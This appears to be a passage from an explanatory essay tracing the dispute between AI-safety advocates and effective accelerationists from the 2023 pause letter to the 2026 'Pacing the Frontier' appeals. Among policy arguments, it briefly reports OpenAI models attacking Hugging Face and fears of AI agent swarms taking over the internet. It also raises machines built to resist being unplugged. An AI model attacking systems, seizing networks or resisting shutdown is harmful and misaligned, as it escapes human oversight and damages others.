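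In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk, who he granted would pass a polygraph. They supply the moral case. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and kept out start-ups and open source projects. The executives end up shaping the rules because the campaigners are naive and they are not. As a precedent, he cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks then grew much larger. This is weak evidence, because banks can grow for many other reasons. The model does not depend on his first argument, since bootleggers, he wrote, use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right.

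He could point to a real proposal. On 16 May 2023, three weeks before the essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a United States Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money. Suppose a licence costs \$10 million a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in \$1 billion, but twice the revenue of a start-up that takes in \$5 million. If the licence also keeps the large company from losing \$50 million in profits to new rivals, the company gains \$40 million overall.

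Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, and Altman told the senators that the rules should not hold back start-ups and open source projects working below the threshold. But an exemption does not help start-ups that want to reach the frontier or developers of powerful open-weight models, so Andreessen's worry holds up well for both groups. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so a regulator who wants to be able to withdraw permission is unlikely to allow their publication.

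The argument that these warnings serve large AI companies applies much less to the pause letter. A halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI and its closest rivals and given everyone else time to catch up. If any companies had a commercial motive to sign, it was those that were behind. Elon Musk, who signed, founded a competing AI company that year.

Nor can a motive make a claim false. It can only make someone's word worth less as evidence, and Bayes' rule shows by how much:

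$$\text{odds of danger after a signature} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{signs} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{signs} \mid \text{no danger})}.$$

If an executive would sign whether or not the extinction risk was real, the signature is not evidence either way. Many of the remaining signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, were academics with no AI model to license.

Andreessen also tried to discount people who warn about AI. He wrote that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers are "paid to be doomers", that people who build AI and warn about it are claiming credit for its importance, and that fear of AI had become a cult. The remark about pay would discredit almost any expert, including an engineer paid to look for cracks in bridges. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as examples of people paid to attack AI, and found a Stanford project that had described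 AI's benefits as well as its risks.

Andreessen advised people to "watch their actions, not their words" when judging those who build AI. An executive who warns of extinction but keeps training larger models may be insincere, or may believe that stopping alone would only give a rival the lead, as in the race between countries.

Andreessen's own firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, which benefit from light regulation, and he ended the essay by promising to back as many AI engineers as it could. By his own standard, readers should discount what he says too. But such interests do not determine what a person will believe. The venture capital firm Point Nine also invests in start-ups, yet its *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* agrees with everything Andreessen said about the benefits of AI but disputes the rest.

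### Critics who wanted more regulation

Some of the people Andreessen accused of being paid doomers had rejected the extinction scenario before he did. On 31 March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a response to the pause letter, which had cited their 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks, but thought that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerated what the products could do. They also thought it drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent and the concentration of power.

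Gebru and her colleagues agreed with Andreessen that the fear of AI minds was misplaced and that it suited the companies selling AI. But they wanted new laws that would make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic media and answer for what their products do. Andreessen wanted no regulatory barriers to open source AI, and thought existing laws already covered every harmful use anyone had proposed. Someone could accept all his arguments that the fear is misplaced and serves AI companies and still side with Gebru and her colleagues, because the case for building AI as fast as possible also depends on his much less developed claim that existing law is enough.

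## How the dispute shaped the movement from 2023 to 2026

E/acc's opposition to AI safety predated the pause letter. On 11 March 2023, eleven days before the letter's date, Jezos and bayeslord debated AI safety on a podcast with Nathan Labenz and others. The chapters of Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* include "Why AI safety is the wrong frame" and "Doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside", and another is about whether people will botch AI as they botched nuclear power.

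Verdon has since said that he set out to be the opposition. In a July 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he said that Twitter's algorithm rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, so opinions on any question gathered at two extremes. He also believed that policy drifts towards wherever opinions gather. By his account, AI safety was at one extreme, so he invented a loud character, Beff Jezos, to occupy the other, though his own views were more moderate. He said that careful arguments took him a long time and few people read them, whereas he could post a hundred short tweets a day.

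### From Twitter to the New York Times

The letter gave the founders something definite to oppose. In early March they were worrying about licences that someone might propose. By June, well-known people had signed a published list of demands, and Altman had asked the Senate for licensing.

Andreessen's move toward e/acc is the best-documented sign of the movement's growth. In March he was not sure he was fully an effective accelerationist. He had put the label in his Twitter profile by late July, when Business Insider wrote about e/acc as an obscure theory that Silicon Valley had taken up. On 16 October he published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which names Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints" and calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Garry Tan, the president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, also adopted the label. The New Atlantis lists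 several more supporters, including the co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom.

On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Two of the directors who had removed him had ties to EA, so accelerationists could present his return as a defeat for their rivals. Forbes identified Verdon on 1 December, using a voice comparison by forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver, and said that naming him was in the public interest. That month the New York Times profiled the movement, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned a defence conference against its attitude to AI.

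The movement became famous in the nine months after the letter, but several other events could also explain its rise. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made the public care about AI. Without it, there would probably have been no letter and a much smaller audience for replies. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that same month. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest donors, and a jury convicted him of fraud two weeks before the OpenAI crisis. Both events damaged EA's reputation independently of e/acc.

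Nadia Asparouhova, who wrote the New Atlantis essay, thinks the argument over AI safety can't explain e/acc's popularity, because many of its new supporters didn't work on AI. She traces it to the public's turn against technology companies after the 2016 election, which left many engineers ashamed of their industry. E/acc, she says, told them that builders were heroes. Her account explains the movement's breadth better than the letter does, but not why the movement took off in 2023, when the backlash was already about six years old. The backlash probably made people receptive to e/acc, while ChatGPT prompted the movement's growth and the letter and statement gave it something to argue about. ChatGPT's release, the letter, the statement and the movement's growth all came within about a year, so nobody can say with much confidence how large the movement would have been without the letter and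 statement.

The dispute also made e/acc sound more hostile to safety than its founders said they were. According to Asparouhova, both founders had repeatedly supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called this work valuable "reliability engineering" and said he wanted only "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

### What the public thought of a pause

The movement won over investors and founders but not the public. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 51 percent would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25 percent would oppose one, with 20 percent neutral and the rest unsure. YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent support that month, and Rethink Priorities thought its own more neutral wording might explain the difference. Both questions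 concerned a temporary halt to some research, which respondents could approve without giving anything up.

In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025, 64 percent said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development, which is close to what e/acc wants. The Institute has an obvious interest in the result, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree to. The question also differs too much from the 2023 question to show a trend. But even a badly slanted question probably wouldn't reduce majority support for e/acc's position to 5 percent.

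### Positions between the two camps

Two technologists who rejected both sides published alternatives in November 2023, around the time of the OpenAI crisis. Jason Crawford, who runs the Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes technological progress, argued in his essay "Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future" that progress should be judged by human well-being and that people have to choose it and work for it. He counted safety as part of progress, not an obstacle to it. His view conflicts with the e/acc founders' trust in a "will of the universe".

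Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in "My techno-optimism". The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", though he also offered "decentralised" and "democratic". He argued that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. He shared e/acc's fear of concentrated power but took the risk of extinction seriously, putting it at around 10 percent.

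In January 2025 Buterin went further and described a form of pause he could accept as a last resort. Industrial AI chips would need fresh authorisation every week from several international bodies, which could only approve all the chips or none. In a crisis, they could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Because the bodies could not switch off one company and spare another, the system would be harder to use to favour incumbents. But it would still give a few bodies power over most of the world's AI, which is what e/acc most dislikes.

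Buterin and Verdon later debated whether anyone can or should steer AI, in a conversation that a16z, Andreessen's firm, published as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). They have much in common. On Manifold, Verdon called security a "cat and mouse game" between attack and defence, and said the answer to harmful AI is better AI protecting computer networks and public health. Buterin thinks defence needs deliberate help to keep up, whereas Verdon expects it to keep up if capable AI is spread widely enough.

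### Verdon's case in 2026

Verdon's main new argument on Manifold was about "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. He said that people act to make the world match their expectations, so people obsessed with AI doom make it more likely. For example, a laboratory that fears a terrible virus may study its close relatives, and one of them may then escape. He also thought that company leaders had learned what product to build from warnings about all-powerful AI, and that the warnings had brought them talented people who were obsessed with building it.

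The last point is plausible, but people who see a danger also take precautions against it, and Verdon gave no reason to think that fear usually does more harm than good. His argument also doesn't show that the danger is small. If talk of doom can bring about doom, then AI must be capable of causing it, an idea Andreessen had called a category error. Verdon said that current models have little or no interest in preserving themselves, because they start up, do some work from notes and shut down. But he accepted that developers could build machines that did care about surviving, and he thought that people who threatened to unplug them or bomb data centres would then provoke a conflict.

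He worried most about concentrated power. He said the greatest danger is a large gap in capability, because whoever is far ahead can predict and control everyone else. He accused Anthropic of being obsessed with a "singleton", a single AI that dominates all others. He considered its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a good person, but thought a company with such a tool would attract people who were not, and who might take it over. He thought a system with many centres could lose one and carry on. He wanted open source models, personal AI that people own outright, and a "Second Amendment for AI compute", after the American right to bear arms. He said safety arguments and regulatory capture tend to appear together, and he feared they would lead to a merger of governments and AI labs.

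One of the interviewers asked Verdon whether he would want China to pause if the United States did. He didn't say, but replied that even if the two countries agreed to a pause, they would secretly keep going because there was "too much upside", an argument others had made before him. Earlier, he and Hsu had agreed that holding AI back would take a world government with control over every computer and every person "in a basement", much as Andreessen had argued in 2023.

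Verdon had softened a little on regulation, saying he had once favoured pure decentralisation but now thought some balance was needed. The founders had argued in 2022 that little information reaches the top, so he thought the top should send few instructions back down. His model was the Federal Reserve, which sets an interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He thought some AI regulation might eventually work this way, but that no current proposal did and that having no regulation was best for now.

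A ceiling on the size of training runs is also a single number, so it would fit rather well. It would also narrow the gap he fears by holding back the leaders and letting others catch up. He could object that governments would exempt themselves, or that one number soon leads to many rules. Those are reasons to distrust the people who would set the ceiling, but they don't show that central control of one number can't work.

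Verdon said "we won" about the campaign against over-regulation, then added "at least for now" and wondered whether the pendulum was swinging back. American policy had moved his way. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, the investor Mark Pincus invoked effective accelerationism by name. In an episode listed on Podfriend, two partners at Andreessen's firm describe a move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race" and point to Trump's AI Action Plan. The episode's description also lists China's rapid progress among the things that changed the debate. The election, competition with China and heavy lobbying by investors would all have pushed policy in this direction without e/acc, though it gave supporters of the change a name for it.

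### The return of the slowdown

On 28 July 2026, shortly after Verdon's interview, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" that development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 names, according to Willison (2026).

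Two more appeals followed. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and scientists had used AI to create new viruses. He quoted each company's promise to stop if it could no longer control the risks, told them "That moment is here", and threatened action in the Senate. In September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes Amodei's fear that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

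| Appeal | Who made it | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Academics, technologists and campaigners | An immediate halt above the level of GPT-4 for at least six months |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Tools that would make a later slowdown possible |
| Sanders's letter, August 2026 | One senator | An immediate pause by three companies |
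| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | The head of Anthropic | A slower pace and a three-part plan for regulating the industry |

The most important change since 2023 is who was asking for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how the cause passed from sceptics and academics to the founders and chief scientists of the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who supports the statement, reprinted a count of early signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), which showed that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories were a small minority of the staff but included a large share of the best-known researchers.

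The wording was also easier to accept. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, said most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that opponents who want AI to go "fast" often imagine slower progress than the signatories would accept. If so, the two sides disagree partly about forecasts. People who don't expect AI to automate its own development see no runaway growth to prevent, so they take the signatories to be asking only for more government.

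Some people with accelerationist sympathies signed. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy told his "accelerationist followers" that he opposed stopping and would fight any permanent pause, but that coordination could now reduce the risk of a disaster. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whom Verdon had just praised for preaching "straight up e/acc gospel", responded favourably to Amodei's essay.

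### Old arguments against new opponents

No reply from Verdon or bayeslord to the July statement or to Amodei's essay has come to light. The most prominent answer came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar and still advised him. Sacks shares e/acc's views on regulation, but is not known to use the label. Even before the July statement he had turned the argument about incumbents on Anthropic. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he objects to calling Chinese open-weight models tainted by theft, since American start-ups build on them, and says that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". (Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.)

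In September Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", much as Andreessen had said in 2023. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he said the companies should slow down if they wished and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted them disciplined by product liability, which makes a company pay for harm its product causes, rather than by a system of government approval. This position is more careful than "accelerate" because it leaves each company free to be cautious, but it does not help with the problem the July signatories described, that no company dares to slow down alone. Liability also works poorly for a disaster so large that the company could never pay for it.

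The suspicion of self-interest is more convincing now than it was against the pause letter, because the letter would have held back the leading company. If every company slows down by the same proportion, the leader keeps its lead. Karpf, who is not an accelerationist and wants more regulation, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. He concludes that the industry shouldn't be allowed to police itself. As with Gebru and her colleagues in 2023, critics who distrust the companies disagree about whether the answer is more government or less.

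Amodei also defended a limited slowdown with an argument about China much like Andreessen's in 2023. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that making superhuman AI safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then to negotiate. China may not be receptive, since it called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

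Some people concerned with AI safety also criticized a pause. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht addresses readers who care only about preventing catastrophe and argues that the most likely versions of a pause would set safety back.

The writer Venkatesh Rao tried to reconcile the two camps. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". One can turn the saying into a simple test. Suppose that pacing delays progress by $P$ months, that a serious accident would lead governments to shut down development for $M$ months, and that pacing lowers the probability of such an accident by $\Delta$. Pacing then gets people to advanced AI sooner, on average, if

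$$\Delta M > P.$$

If a disaster would bring a five-year shutdown, a six-month delay saves time on average if it lowers the probability of that disaster by more than 10 percentage points. Accelerationists who blame public fear for the stagnation of nuclear power already believe that such a shutdown could be long. They can still reject pacing if they think that accidents are unlikely or that a slower pace would not prevent them, but not just because it is slower.
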